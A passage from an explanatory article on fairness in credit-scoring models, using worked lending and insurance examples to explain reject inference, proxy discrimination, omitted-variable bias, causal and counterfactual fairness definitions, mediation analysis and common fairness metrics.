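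Repeatedly retraining a model on approved applicants can strengthen its old rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which the model accepts only people with a certain feature, all of whom have good outcomes. Retraining on those people alone pushes the weight on that feature to the highest value allowed.

### What reject inference can repair

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, which does not improve the model. If a lender adds refused applicants to a logistic regression with their predicted risks as labels and refits it, the weights do not change. They change only if the analyst adds an assumption, such as that refused applicants are 20% riskier than predicted, and the analyst cannot test that assumption with the data.

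This helps explain why practitioners disagree about reject inference. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance while others see moderate improvements. Women's World Banking's *Beyond Biases* is more optimistic and argues that the method could reduce the harm from feedback loops in credit approval.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes with a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but did not separately affect whether anyone observed it. For loans, this would be something that predicts repayment but the lender ignored when deciding. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined two credit datasets and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this is to be expected, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any recorded characteristic that helps.

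Refused applications may not record the same information as approved ones. In the LendingClub data, a refused application lists the amount requested, while a funded loan may list a smaller amount that the credit department approved.

New information gives lenders a sounder basis for estimating the risk of applicants they refuse. Lenders can follow refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, although someone who keeps up with credit card payments may still struggle with a mortgage. They can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom they would normally refuse. In the income-only case, 100 such loans to low-income applicants would lose an expected $65,000 and estimate the default rate with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the true default rate had fallen to 8% without the lender noticing, the loans would instead make an expected profit of $5,000.

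### Models that copy past decisions

Some models are trained on past approvals instead of repayment. Public US mortgage data, for example, record what the lender decided but not whether the borrower repaid, so a model trained on them predicts what lenders would decide. Trial loans to randomly chosen applicants would not correct such a model, because it is not trained on repayment.

A model of this kind preserves any mistake in the old rule, including one that applied equally to both groups. Suppose that in the bell-curve example, with mean incomes of 70 and 60, loan officers required an income of 80 out of habit, although lending was profitable from 60 upwards. A model trained on their decisions learns the minimum of 80, which gives an approval ratio of 0.51. A model trained on accurate repayment data covering all incomes would learn the minimum of 60, which gives a ratio of 0.72.

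If the officers treated the groups differently, the model can learn that too. When they required savings only from low-income members of B, they approved 56% of low-income applicants in neighbourhood S, where most of B lives, and 83% of those elsewhere. A model trained on these decisions would count living in S against an applicant, even though low-income residents of S default no more often than low-income people elsewhere.

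## How a correlated feature comes to stand in for group membership

Neighbourhood S gets no weight in the income-only case because people with the same income default equally often wherever they live. Suppose instead that members of group B default more often than members of group A with the same income. Because most residents of S belong to B, living in S then predicts a higher risk of default, and a blind model raises its estimate for everyone who lives there.

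### A blind estimate is a weighted average

Let r_A(x) be the default rate among members of A with features x, and r_B(x) the default rate among members of B with the same features. A blind model can't separate the two groups, so its best estimate for someone with features x is the default rate of everyone who shares those features:

p(x) = P(A | x) × r_A(x) + P(B | x) × r_B(x)

P(A | x) and P(B | x) are the shares of people with features x who belong to group A and group B. The lender never has to calculate these shares, because fitting a model to repayment records produces the weighted average even if nobody recorded the groups.

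*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses invented health insurance records to show how smoking can stand in for sex. Among women, smokers make 24.1 claims per 100 policies and non-smokers 21.4. Among men, the figures are 16.7 and 15.9. Women make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers. An insurer that ignores sex therefore expects 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers, a difference of 5.3. Yet smoking adds only 2.7 claims among women and 0.7 among men. Most of the 5.3 difference arises because the smokers are mostly women and the non-smokers mostly men.

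Rearranging the formula shows when this happens:

p(x) = r_A(x) + P(B | x) × [r_B(x) − r_A(x)]

The term in square brackets is the residual group difference, meaning the difference in recorded default that remains between groups among people with the same permitted features. Now compare two applicants who have the same finances but live in different neighbourhoods. If neighbourhood has no effect on default within either group, their estimates differ by

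[P(B | S) − P(B | elsewhere)] × (r_B − r_A)

where every term refers to people with those finances. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so proxy use has two conditions. The feature must help to predict group among people who are otherwise alike, and risk must differ by group among people with the same features.

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for insurance prices that ignore a protected attribute. Both conditions are necessary for proxy discrimination to affect such prices. With two groups they are also sufficient, but with three or more they may not be, because the differences between groups can cancel out.

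### Correlation with and without proxying

Two examples in the 2024 paper use the same customers. Half are women, with an average age of 35, and half are men, with an average age of 45. Within each sex, ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. Age therefore helps predict sex. A 30-year-old customer has a 73% chance of being a woman, compared with 27% for a 50-year-old.

In the first example, a customer's expected claims equal their age in some unit of money, regardless of sex. Sex affects only how widely claims vary around that average. An insurer therefore charges a 30-year-old 30 whether or not it knows the customer's sex. Age has proxy capacity here, but the insurer doesn't use that capacity to set the price.

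In the second example, a man's expected claims equal his age minus 10, and those of a woman between 20 and 40 equal her age plus 20 because of possible pregnancies. At 30, a woman's expected claims are 50 and a man's are 20. The blind price is 0.73 × 50 + 0.27 × 20, or about 42, which is more than twice the man's expected claims and less than the woman's.

If men and women had the same age distribution, a 30-year-old would be equally likely to be either, and the blind price at that age would be 35, even though the customer's own risk would be unchanged. Lindholm and colleagues base their definition of proxy discrimination on this comparison. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if its prices stay the same when only the association between the protected attribute and the other features changes. An averaged-out score meets this requirement because it uses the same group weights for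 every applicant.

### The hidden-difference case

The hidden-difference case changes the lending example only by making members of B default 6 percentage points more often at each income. Incomes and neighbourhoods stay the same, with 80% of B and 20% of A living in S at every income level.

| | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Blind estimate in S | Blind estimate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
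| High income | 5% | 11% | 9.2% | 5.75% |
| Low income | 15% | 21% | 20.3% | 17.0% |

Of the 460 high-income applicants in S, 320 (about 70%) belong to B, so the estimate for them is A's rate of 5% plus 70% of the 6-point difference between the groups, or about 9.2%. Outside S, only 80 of the 640 high-income applicants belong to B, so the estimate is 5.75%, which is 0.75 points above A's rate.

With the cut-off still at 8.5%, the lender now approves only high-income applicants who live outside S. It approves 56% of A and 8% of B, which gives an approval gap of 48 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio of 0.14. In the income-only case the gap was 30 points and the ratio was 0.57.

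The lender also makes mistakes about individuals in both groups. It refuses 140 high-income members of A because they live in S, although people of their group and income default only 5% of the time. It approves 80 high-income members of B who live elsewhere, although people like them default 11% of the time.

A profit-seeking lender has a reason to keep the feature despite these mistakes. On the earlier figures, the lender expects to earn $350 on a high-income member of A and lose $250 on a high-income member of B. It makes $176,000 if its model includes neighbourhood and $145,000 if the model uses income alone. A lender that openly used group membership would approve 70% of A and nobody from B, making $245,000. Including neighbourhood therefore recovers almost a third of the profit the lender loses to the ban on using group membership.

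Removing neighbourhood from the model brings approvals back to 70% of A and 40% of B. The risk estimates become 7.2% for high-income applicants and 19.0% for low-income ones. Each is still a weighted average of the two groups' risks, and income also predicts group, since B makes up 36% of high-income applicants and 67% of low-income ones. The estimates therefore differ by 11.8 points, although the difference between income levels within each group is only 10 points. The extra 1.8 points come from the difference in risk between the groups, and they change no decisions at this cut-off.

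If the lender's file contained another feature with the same 80/20 split, such as where applicants shop, that feature could fully replace neighbourhood. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that banning obvious proxies leads models to use less intuitive ones. They consider this inevitable when a banned trait has predictive power that no permitted data can capture more directly. But this substitution depends on a residual group difference, which the income-only case lacks.

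### Omitted-variable bias

Econometricians call the same effect omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the variables correlated with it pick up some of its effect. Suppose the true relation is

default = b₀ + b₁ × (high income) + b₂ × (lives in S) + c × (belongs to B) + error

If the lender leaves out group, the weight on S becomes b₂ + c × d, where d is the weight on S in a second regression that predicts membership of B from income and neighbourhood. In the hidden-difference case, b₂ is zero, c is 6 points and d is 0.56, so S gets a weight of about 3.4 points. The next table gives the weights from three linear regressions, in percentage points of default risk.

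| Features in the model | High income | Lives in S | Belongs to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −11.8 | | |
| Income and neighbourhood | −11.2 | +3.4 | |
| Income, neighbourhood and group | −10.0 | 0 | +6.0 |

An auditor who knows applicants' groups can test for proxies by adding group membership to the model and seeing which weights move. In the income-only case, no weights would move. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator relied on the same idea without naming it, treating any variable whose weight shifted as one that might contribute to unfair discrimination.

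Taken literally, that standard applies to income as well as neighbourhood, since the weight on income falls from 11.2 to 10. The size of the change is more informative, because neighbourhood loses all of its weight while income loses about a tenth.

The test also depends on the type of model. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, considers two features that are exact copies of each other and of the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either feature a weight of 1 on its own but gives each a weight of 0.5 when it has both. An auditor would conclude that whichever feature the model started with was a proxy for the other. In logistic regression, adding a variable that helps to predict default can change the weights of the other features even if it is unrelated to them.

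### Where a residual group difference comes from

The hidden-difference case doesn't specify why members of B default more often at the same income. At least three explanations fit the numbers exactly.

One reason groups can default at different rates even at the same income is wealth that the lender doesn't measure. Some borrowers have a cushion, such as savings or relatives who can cover a missed payment. Suppose that high-income borrowers default 2% of the time with a cushion and 17% of the time without one. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have a cushion, the groups' default rates are 5% and 11%. With the same shares at low incomes, default rates of 12% with a cushion and 27% without one would produce the 15% and 21% in the example.

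Label bias can produce the same gap. If 5% of high-income borrowers in each group actually default, but the lender wrongly records defaults for another 6% of those in group B, the recorded default rates are again 5% for group A and 11% for group B.

The lender may also treat borrowers differently after making the loan. Suppose 11% of high-income borrowers in each group fall behind on their payments. The lender offers payment plans to those in A but no help to those in B, and the default rate among A's high-income borrowers drops to 5%. The recorded defaults are accurate this time, but the lender's unequal treatment caused the difference between the groups.

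All three situations could produce identical data on income, neighbourhood, group and recorded default. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as bank balances, month-by-month payment records or a log of who received offers of help. Several causes may also operate at once, and errors in recorded income can add to the difference.

If unmeasured wealth causes the residual group difference, the lender could remove that difference by asking about savings and family support. The weight on neighbourhood would then return to zero, and the lender would approve only high-income applicants with a financial cushion, 56% of A and 16% of B. This would end the proxy use but leave a 40-point approval gap, because both income and wealth differ between the groups.

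Information on savings would not correct false default records or unequal payment plans. To fix those, the lender would have to change how it keeps records and treats borrowers.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish between protected traits by why they predict an outcome. Some do so only because they are linked to something else that a firm could measure, and cheaper, more detailed data can then reduce proxy discrimination. Others predict the outcome directly, as genes predict some diseases, or for reasons nobody has identified. For these traits, more data tends to give the model better proxies. Adding features to a lending model can therefore reduce or increase proxy use, depending partly on whether the features measure the cause of the residual difference.

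### How proxying can hide a gap

Proxy use widens the approval gap in the hidden-difference case, but it can also narrow or reverse a gap. Suppose that high-income applicants in both groups default 5% of the time, while low-income applicants default 15% of the time in A and only 7% in B. Living in S now indicates lower risk among low-income applicants. The blind model estimates their risk at 7.9% in S and 12.3% elsewhere, so the lender approves everyone with a high income and, among low-income applicants, only those in S.

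The model therefore approves 76% of A and 88% of B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. Without neighbourhood, the model would approve 70% of A and 40% of B, and the ratio of 0.57 would fail. Yet the model that passes relies more on a proxy, and it still misclassifies individuals. It approves 60 low-income members of A whose risk is 15% and refuses 120 low-income members of B whose risk is 7%.

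Lindholm and colleagues found the same pattern in their second insurance example when they strengthened the correlation between age and sex. Women in the example pay less than men on average because they are younger, but proxying for sex raises their prices and offsets part of that difference. If the average ages were 30 years apart instead of 10, women would pay about 10 less than men under the blind price, and about 24 less under a price that gave both sexes equal weight at every age.

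Proxying can also hide the effect of a legitimate feature. Lindholm and colleagues (2022) simulated a health insurance portfolio in which women had higher expected costs than men and most smokers were men. The blind price, calculated without gender, understated the cost of smoking because smokers were mostly men, who were otherwise cheaper to insure.

### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

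Researchers agree more about how proxying works than about what counts as proxy discrimination. Tschantz surveys the definitions and breaks them into elements. One is proxy capacity. Another is use, which means the feature helps determine the model's output. A stricter element, capacity-induced use, requires that the model use the feature because of its proxy capacity.

Ordinary data often contain features that can reveal group membership. Legal scholars call these "redundant encodings", a term that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies to postcodes in loan models. Features can also reveal membership in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites names on a CV as a single revealing feature and browsing history as a revealing combination.

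Some lenders may nevertheless want to screen for capacity alone, because they can do so before building any model. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes such a test, which flags a feature if members of a group are much more likely than non-members to have some value or range of values. The lender chooses how much more likely. Members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in S, so a threshold of three would flag neighbourhood. It would not flag income, because members of B are only twice as likely to have a low income.

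The result for neighbourhood is the same in the income-only case, where it adds nothing to a model's predictions, and in the hidden-difference case, where using it denies loans to most of B's high-income applicants. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, prefers a test that doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Under the US Federal Reserve's narrower definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group, so whether it is a proxy depends on the outcome. That dependence is inconvenient for screening features in advance, but without it an auditor can't tell whether a particular approval gap comes from proxying.

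The definition becomes stricter, though still broad, if the model must also use the proxy. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) adapt an earlier definition by Datta and co-workers that examines the calculation inside a model. They look for any part of that calculation that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential. In a linear model, such a part can combine several weighted features, or fractions of them. Association is the part's squared correlation with the attribute, and influence is the part's variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

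A combination of features can be a stronger proxy than any single feature, so a search for proxies should include combinations. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 census variables. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73 with racial composition, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85.

This test flags even the income-only model. Income in that model has an association of 0.09 with group and accounts for all of the variation in the output, and Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either measure much above 0.05. Any model whose average output differs between groups counts as a proxy to some degree, because the test examines the whole model as well as its parts.

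They let the auditor exempt a feature whose use is justified. With income exempt, the income-only model passes the test. In the hidden-difference case, the test still flags neighbourhood, which has an association of 0.36 and an influence of about 0.08. It would also flag neighbourhood if local factory closures made residents of both groups riskier, because its result doesn't depend on why a feature is useful.

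Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from that disproportionate effect. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of cancer, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

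Under this definition, the firm does not have to know what its model is doing, although intent matters in law. Prince and Schwarcz contrast these unwitting cases with redlining, in which lenders and insurers refused to serve mostly Black areas in order to avoid Black customers.

Tschantz gives a similar example from medicine. Doctors use a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant to predict sickle-cell anaemia, and the test is correlated with race. The test has both capacity and use, but calling its use proxy discrimination would be odd because race has nothing to do with why the test works. Income has the same role in the income-only case. The next table applies three of the definitions to the two features in the lending example.

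| What counts as a proxy | Income, income-only case | Neighbourhood, income-only case | Income, hidden-difference case | Neighbourhood, hidden-difference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature with capacity | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes, weakly | Yes |
| A feature with association and influence (Yeom and colleagues) | Yes, unless exempt | No | Yes, unless exempt | Yes |
| A feature useful because of its link with group (Prince and Schwarcz) | No | No | Partly | Yes |

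Only the last definition distinguishes an income gap from proxying without someone first deciding that income is acceptable. It is also the hardest to apply, because an auditor needs to know applicants' groups and why each feature predicts default. It covers only practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whereas the definition Lindholm and colleagues use applies regardless of which group benefits.

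Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that proxy discrimination is a matter of degree. In the hidden-difference case, for example, 10 of the 11.2 points of weight on income reflect how income affects default within each group, and the other 1.2 come from income's link with group membership.

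## Whether income is a legitimate reason or itself a proxy

Income affects whether a borrower can repay, but group membership can affect income, for instance when employers discriminate. Two people can therefore agree that income causes the whole approval gap in the income-only case and still disagree about whether the gap is discrimination. A causal diagram helps locate the disagreement. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

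- group → income → repayment
- group → neighbourhood
- group → other circumstances, such as family wealth → repayment

The income-only case has only the first two chains. The third chain is one way to produce the hidden-difference case. The lender's model adds an arrow from every feature it uses to the decision, which creates routes from group to decision. The dispute is about which of those routes are acceptable.

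### Resolving variables and proxies

One approach, from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), is to label some variables as "resolving", meaning that group membership influences them in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable would not count gender's effect on admission through that choice as discrimination.

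A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows runs from group to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy, by contrast, is a variable that group influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A model is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy would leave its predictions the same overall:

P( R | do(Z = z) ) = P( R | do(Z = z′) ) for all values z and z′

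Here R is the prediction, Z is the proxy, and do(Z = z) means setting the proxy to z rather than observing that value. In the income-only case, residents of neighbourhood S default more often than other people, but moving an applicant into S would change neither their risk nor the model's estimate.

Kilbertus and colleagues call the first definition sceptical because it treats every path from group membership as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. They call the second benevolent because it allows every path that does not pass through a proxy.

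The income-only model passes if income is classed as a resolving variable, but fails if income is classed as a proxy, because changing income from high to low raises the estimate from 5% to 15%. This classification matters less in the hidden-difference case. Even someone who accepts income as a legitimate reason will object that moving a high-income applicant into S raises the estimate from 5.75% to 9.2%.

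Labelling a whole variable is also rather imprecise. If the lender in the hidden-difference case uses only income, calling income a resolving variable means also accepting the 1.8 points of its weight that come from its link with group.

Even after an analyst has decided which variables are legitimate reasons for a lending decision, called resolving variables, lending records can't always show whether group affects a model's predictions only through them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal structures that generate identical data and the same best prediction. Group affects the prediction only through the resolving variable in one structure, but also through a second path in the other. An auditor needs outside knowledge of how the data arose to distinguish them.

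### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to the same applicant in another group. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to that group, with every consequence that membership would have had. Formally, for an applicant with features x in group g, and for any other group g′ and decision d,

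P( D_g(U) = d | x, g ) = P( D_g′(U) = d | x, g )

D_g is the decision when group is set to g, and U stands for background factors that group does not affect. The analyst infers U from what is known about the applicant, changes the group, and then recalculates everything that depends on group, including income.

To apply this to the income-only case, suppose that everyone would hold the same income rank in the other group as in their own. High incomes go to the top 70% of A and the top 40% of B, so anyone ranked below the top 40% but within the top 70% would have a high income in A and a low one in B. This range includes 300 of A's 700 high-income applicants and 300 of B's 600 low-income applicants. Switching groups would change the decision for these 600 of the 2,000 applicants, so the model fails, although its risk estimates are exactly right.

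Kusner and colleagues discuss a case in which a person's group affects their employment, because some employers are prejudiced, and employment affects default. Who defaults then depends partly on group, so a lender would be counterfactually unfair even if it knew every outcome in advance and based its decisions on them.

The lender can pass most simply by using only information that group membership does not affect. In the example, that is an applicant's rank within their own group. The top 40% of each group have high incomes and a 5% risk. The next 30% have high incomes in A and low incomes in B, so their average risk is 10%. Everyone below them has a 15% risk. With the cut-off at 8.5%, the lender approves the top 40% of each group. The approval gap disappears, but nobody in B gains a loan, and 300 members of A with a 5% risk lose theirs. Expected profit falls from $385,000 to $280,000.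 If the cut-off were just above 10%, the lender would approve 70% of each group, including 300 members of B whose actual risk is 15%.

This lender has to know each applicant's group to work out the rank, so its model can't ignore group membership. Kusner and colleagues show that ignoring it can cause unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sees only the colour of the car overcharges members of that race, but it could correct for their preference for red cars if it also knew their race.

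Nobody can check the assumption about ranks, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that an analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. A Black applicant's White counterpart might have parents as wealthy as the applicant's own, or parents with the wealth typical of White families, and the two choices can give different answers.

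### Choosing which routes count

Path-specific accounts let the analyst object to some causal routes from group to decision and accept others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair routes only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every route counts as unfair. Kusner and colleagues offer a similar variant, and they would accept the route through the Berkeley applicants' choice of course if the applicants chose freely.

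The next table applies the definitions to the blind model that has access to both income and neighbourhood.

| Test | Income-only case | Hidden-difference case |
|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination, with income as a resolving variable | Passes | Fails |
| No proxy discrimination, with neighbourhood as the proxy | Passes | Fails |
| No proxy discrimination, with income as the proxy | Fails | Fails |
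| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails |
| Path-specific fairness, with only the income route accepted | Passes | Fails |

A path can also be split into parts, only some of which are objectionable. In the earlier bell-curve example, the spreads are equal, mean incomes are 70 in A and 60 in B, and the minimum income is 60. If half of the difference in means came from pay discrimination and half from differences in experience, an analyst might object only to the first half. Chiappa and Gillam propose correcting the affected features instead of discarding them, which here means adding 5 to every income in B. This would raise B's approval rate from 50% to 60%, while adding 10 would raise it to 69%, the same as A's.

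The correction keeps the differences between individuals within B, but it requires knowing each applicant's group and estimating how much each cause contributes. It also doesn't change borrowers' actual incomes, so an applicant from B who earns 56 qualifies as if they earned 61 but must repay the loan out of 56.

### Splitting a gap into direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a gap runs through each route and leaves open whether the route is fair. A mediator is a variable on the route from group to decision, such as income. Let D(g, m) be the decision for a member of group g with mediator value m, and let M(g) be the value that the person would have in group g. With group A as the baseline,

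direct effect = E[ D(B, M(A)) ] − E[ D(A, M(A)) ]

indirect effect = E[ D(B, M(B)) ] − E[ D(B, M(A)) ]

where E is the average over applicants. The two effects add up to the total gap.

In the income-only case, the lender would approve 70% of B if B had A's incomes, the same share as A. The direct effect is therefore zero, and all 30 points of the gap are indirect. In the hidden-difference case, the lender approves 56% of A and 8% of B. If B had A's incomes but stayed in its own neighbourhoods, the lender would approve 14% of B, so 42 of the 48 points are direct and 6 are indirect.

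Calling those 42 points "direct" is misleading, because group is not an input to the model. The whole direct effect runs through neighbourhood, which the calculation left out of the mediators. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If A had B's incomes but kept its own neighbourhoods, the lender would approve 32% of A, so income would account for 24 points and neighbourhood for the other 24. Income accounts for less in the first calculation because most of B lives in S, where the lender refuses everyone.

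*Decomposing Discrimination* applies this kind of analysis to refusals of Black and White mortgage applicants in New York State in 2022. Using a random sample of 30,000 applications, it estimates how refusal depends on race and finances, then calculates how often Black applicants would be refused if their finances were distributed like those of White applicants in similar areas. Adjusting for the local area's income and minority share raises the gap in refusal rates slightly, from 7.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

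| Route from race to refusal | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 |
| Credit score | 1.6 |
| Income | 1.4 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 |
| All other routes ("direct") | 1.9 |

Applicants' finances thus account for about three-quarters of the gap. The income row understates income's role because income is also part of the debt-to-income ratio. The direct effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

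The paper's claim that the 1.9 points are a lower bound on direct discrimination is too strong, because the data omit savings and job history. If lenders considered these, any effect they had beyond the four measured mediators would count as direct. In the paper's sensitivity test, a missing factor could explain away the direct effect if it were even moderately associated with both race and refusal (a risk ratio of 1.68 with each).

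The analysis also needs the usual assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediators and the decision, although the paper says its method tolerates such factors. The proof treats the refusal rate among people who already have certain finances as the rate that would result from giving people those finances, and this step fails if such factors exist.

Another weakness is that the public data omit credit scores. The paper infers them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the stated reasons for refusal for rejected ones. The second method uses the lending decision to estimate a score that is then treated as a cause of that decision, which could overstate how much of the gap arises through credit scores. The finding that finances account for much of the gap is plausible, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

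### Whether race can be a cause

All these methods assume that an applicant could have belonged to another group. Some statisticians reject this assumption for race and sex. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, trace the objection to Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can assign a drug to a patient but can't assign a race to a person, and it is unclear how much of the person would stay the same if the experimenter could.

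One reply is to vary the race that a decision-maker perceives, for instance by putting different names on identical CVs. This method suits a loan officer, but an automated model that isn't given applicants' race doesn't perceive it, so the effect of perceived race on the model is zero however large the approval gap between groups.

A more useful reply for lending is to imagine changing income instead of race. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) discusses when a regression can show how much racial inequality would remain if groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status early in life. In the hidden-difference case, giving B the same incomes as A would reduce the approval gap from 48 points to 42. The arithmetic is the same as for the direct effect.

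Kusner and colleagues defend the original question by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if such changes were possible. A causal diagram represents group membership separately from its effects, on the assumption that each arrow could change without altering the rest. They compare this with drawing an arrow from being Catholic to believing in the resurrection. The belief helps define Catholicism, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from it. In their view, many supposed effects of sex or race are likewise part of what the category means in a society. If low pay is one of them, comparing a man and a woman with equal incomes removes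 some of what the comparison was meant to measure.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies that a causal comparison need not hold everything else equal. A study can compare a decision-maker's responses to two files that differ only in race, or to two files that also differ in the other ways that the groups typically differ. Both effects are well defined, but they can differ greatly. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates by the second measure but not by the first. In the income-only case, the first effect is zero and the second is 30 points. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether income differences belong in the comparison, which is the original dispute.

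### What each view asks of a lender

None of the main positions on income justifies the weight on neighbourhood in the hidden-difference case, because living in S does not make anyone less able to repay. A lender can therefore remove that weight without deciding whether income is a legitimate reason or a proxy.

The argument for using income is that borrowers repay loans out of it, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. In the income-only case, to approve 70% of both groups without refusing anyone it now accepts, the lender would have to lend to 300 low-income members of B. It would expect 45 of them to default and would lose $195,000. On this view, the lender should keep the income rule, measure income accurately and accept the resulting approval gap. The argument supports giving income only as much weight as its effect on repayment justifies. It does not justify a minimum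 income set too high out of habit, or the extra weight income gets because it is linked to group membership.

Critics of the income rule look at how applicants came to have their incomes. Suppose a prejudiced employer turns down one of two equally qualified people, and that person then earns less and can't get a mortgage. The lender has judged the risk correctly, but the employer's prejudice has now harmed the applicant twice. If owning a home would have helped the family build wealth, their children may be worse off too. A lender that accepts this argument would correct incomes for the effect of discrimination or rank applicants within their own group. Either method conflicts with the legal ban on using group membership, and someone has to bear the cost of any extra defaults. Kusner and colleagues concede that banks may find this unfair when they did not cause the original disadvantage.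 They hope that fairer lending would help more businesses owned by disadvantaged groups succeed and so gradually weaken prejudice against those groups.

One can also think the income gap unjust and still leave the model alone. *Decomposing Discrimination* takes roughly this position, arguing that the indirect part of a gap should be remedied upstream, through measures such as wealth redistribution, community reinvestment and changes to underwriting guidelines. The income-only case supports this. If 300 more members of B had high incomes, the same rule would approve 70% of both groups. Only 15 of the 300 new borrowers would default instead of 45, and the lender would gain $105,000 instead of losing $195,000.

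The weakness of this position is that a lender can agree with it and do nothing, while the people it refuses today wait for someone else to close the income gap. Lending also partly shapes that gap, because access to credit affects what people can later earn and own. A lender that takes the argument seriously would at least publish the gap in approval rates between groups and how much of it is due to income. It could also offer smaller loans, with payments that lower-income applicants can afford.

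## What the common fairness metrics show in each case

Most fairness metrics use only three facts about each applicant: their group, the model's output and whether they repay. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes the three families into which these metrics are usually divided, all of which compare groups. Independence metrics compare approval rates. Separation metrics compare approval rates among people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay. Sufficiency metrics compare outcomes among people who received the same decision or estimate.

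The next table shows the main metrics for both versions of the worked example, with the cut-off at 8.5%. In the hidden-difference case, the model uses income and neighbourhood. Each metric requires the quantity in the second column to be the same in both groups.

| Metric | Quantity compared | Income-only case (A, B) | Hidden-difference case (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(approved), given group | 70%, 40% | 56%, 8% |
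| Equal opportunity | P(approved), given group and repayment | 72%, 43% | 58%, 9% |
| Equalized odds | The row above, and P(approved), given group and default | 44%, 18% | 35%, 5% |
| Predictive parity | P(default), given group and approval | 5%, 5% | 5%, 11% |
| Calibration within groups | P(default), given group and estimate | Equal | Unequal |

### Metrics based on approvals

Demographic parity fails in both cases, by 30 and 48 percentage points.

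*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, a metric that compares approval rates only among people who would repay. In the income-only case, 920 members of A would repay and the lender approves 665 of them, or 72%. In B it approves 380 of 890, or 43%. The lender also fails this metric in both cases, so neither metric shows the source of the gap.

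The larger gaps in the hidden-difference case do not reliably indicate proxy use either. If the lender raised the cut-off from 8.5% to 9.5%, it would also approve high-income residents of S, whose estimated risk is 9.2%. Approval rates would then be 70% and 40%, and approval rates among people who would repay would be 72% and 43%, as in the income-only case. The model would be unchanged and would still put weight on neighbourhood. As Atif and Giudici point out, metrics of this kind assess a model together with a cut-off.

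Equal opportunity is also hard to measure, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by identifying people who had sent near-identical applications to several lenders. Among those who obtained a mortgage and did not default, more than two-thirds of Black applicants had received at least one refusal, compared with about half of White applicants. The comparison leaves out applicants who were refused by every lender they tried.

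### Default rates and calibration

Predictive parity does distinguish the two cases. In the income-only case, 5% of approved applicants in each group default. In the hidden-difference case, 5% default in group A and 11% in group B.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every estimate the model makes. For each estimate v and each group g, it requires

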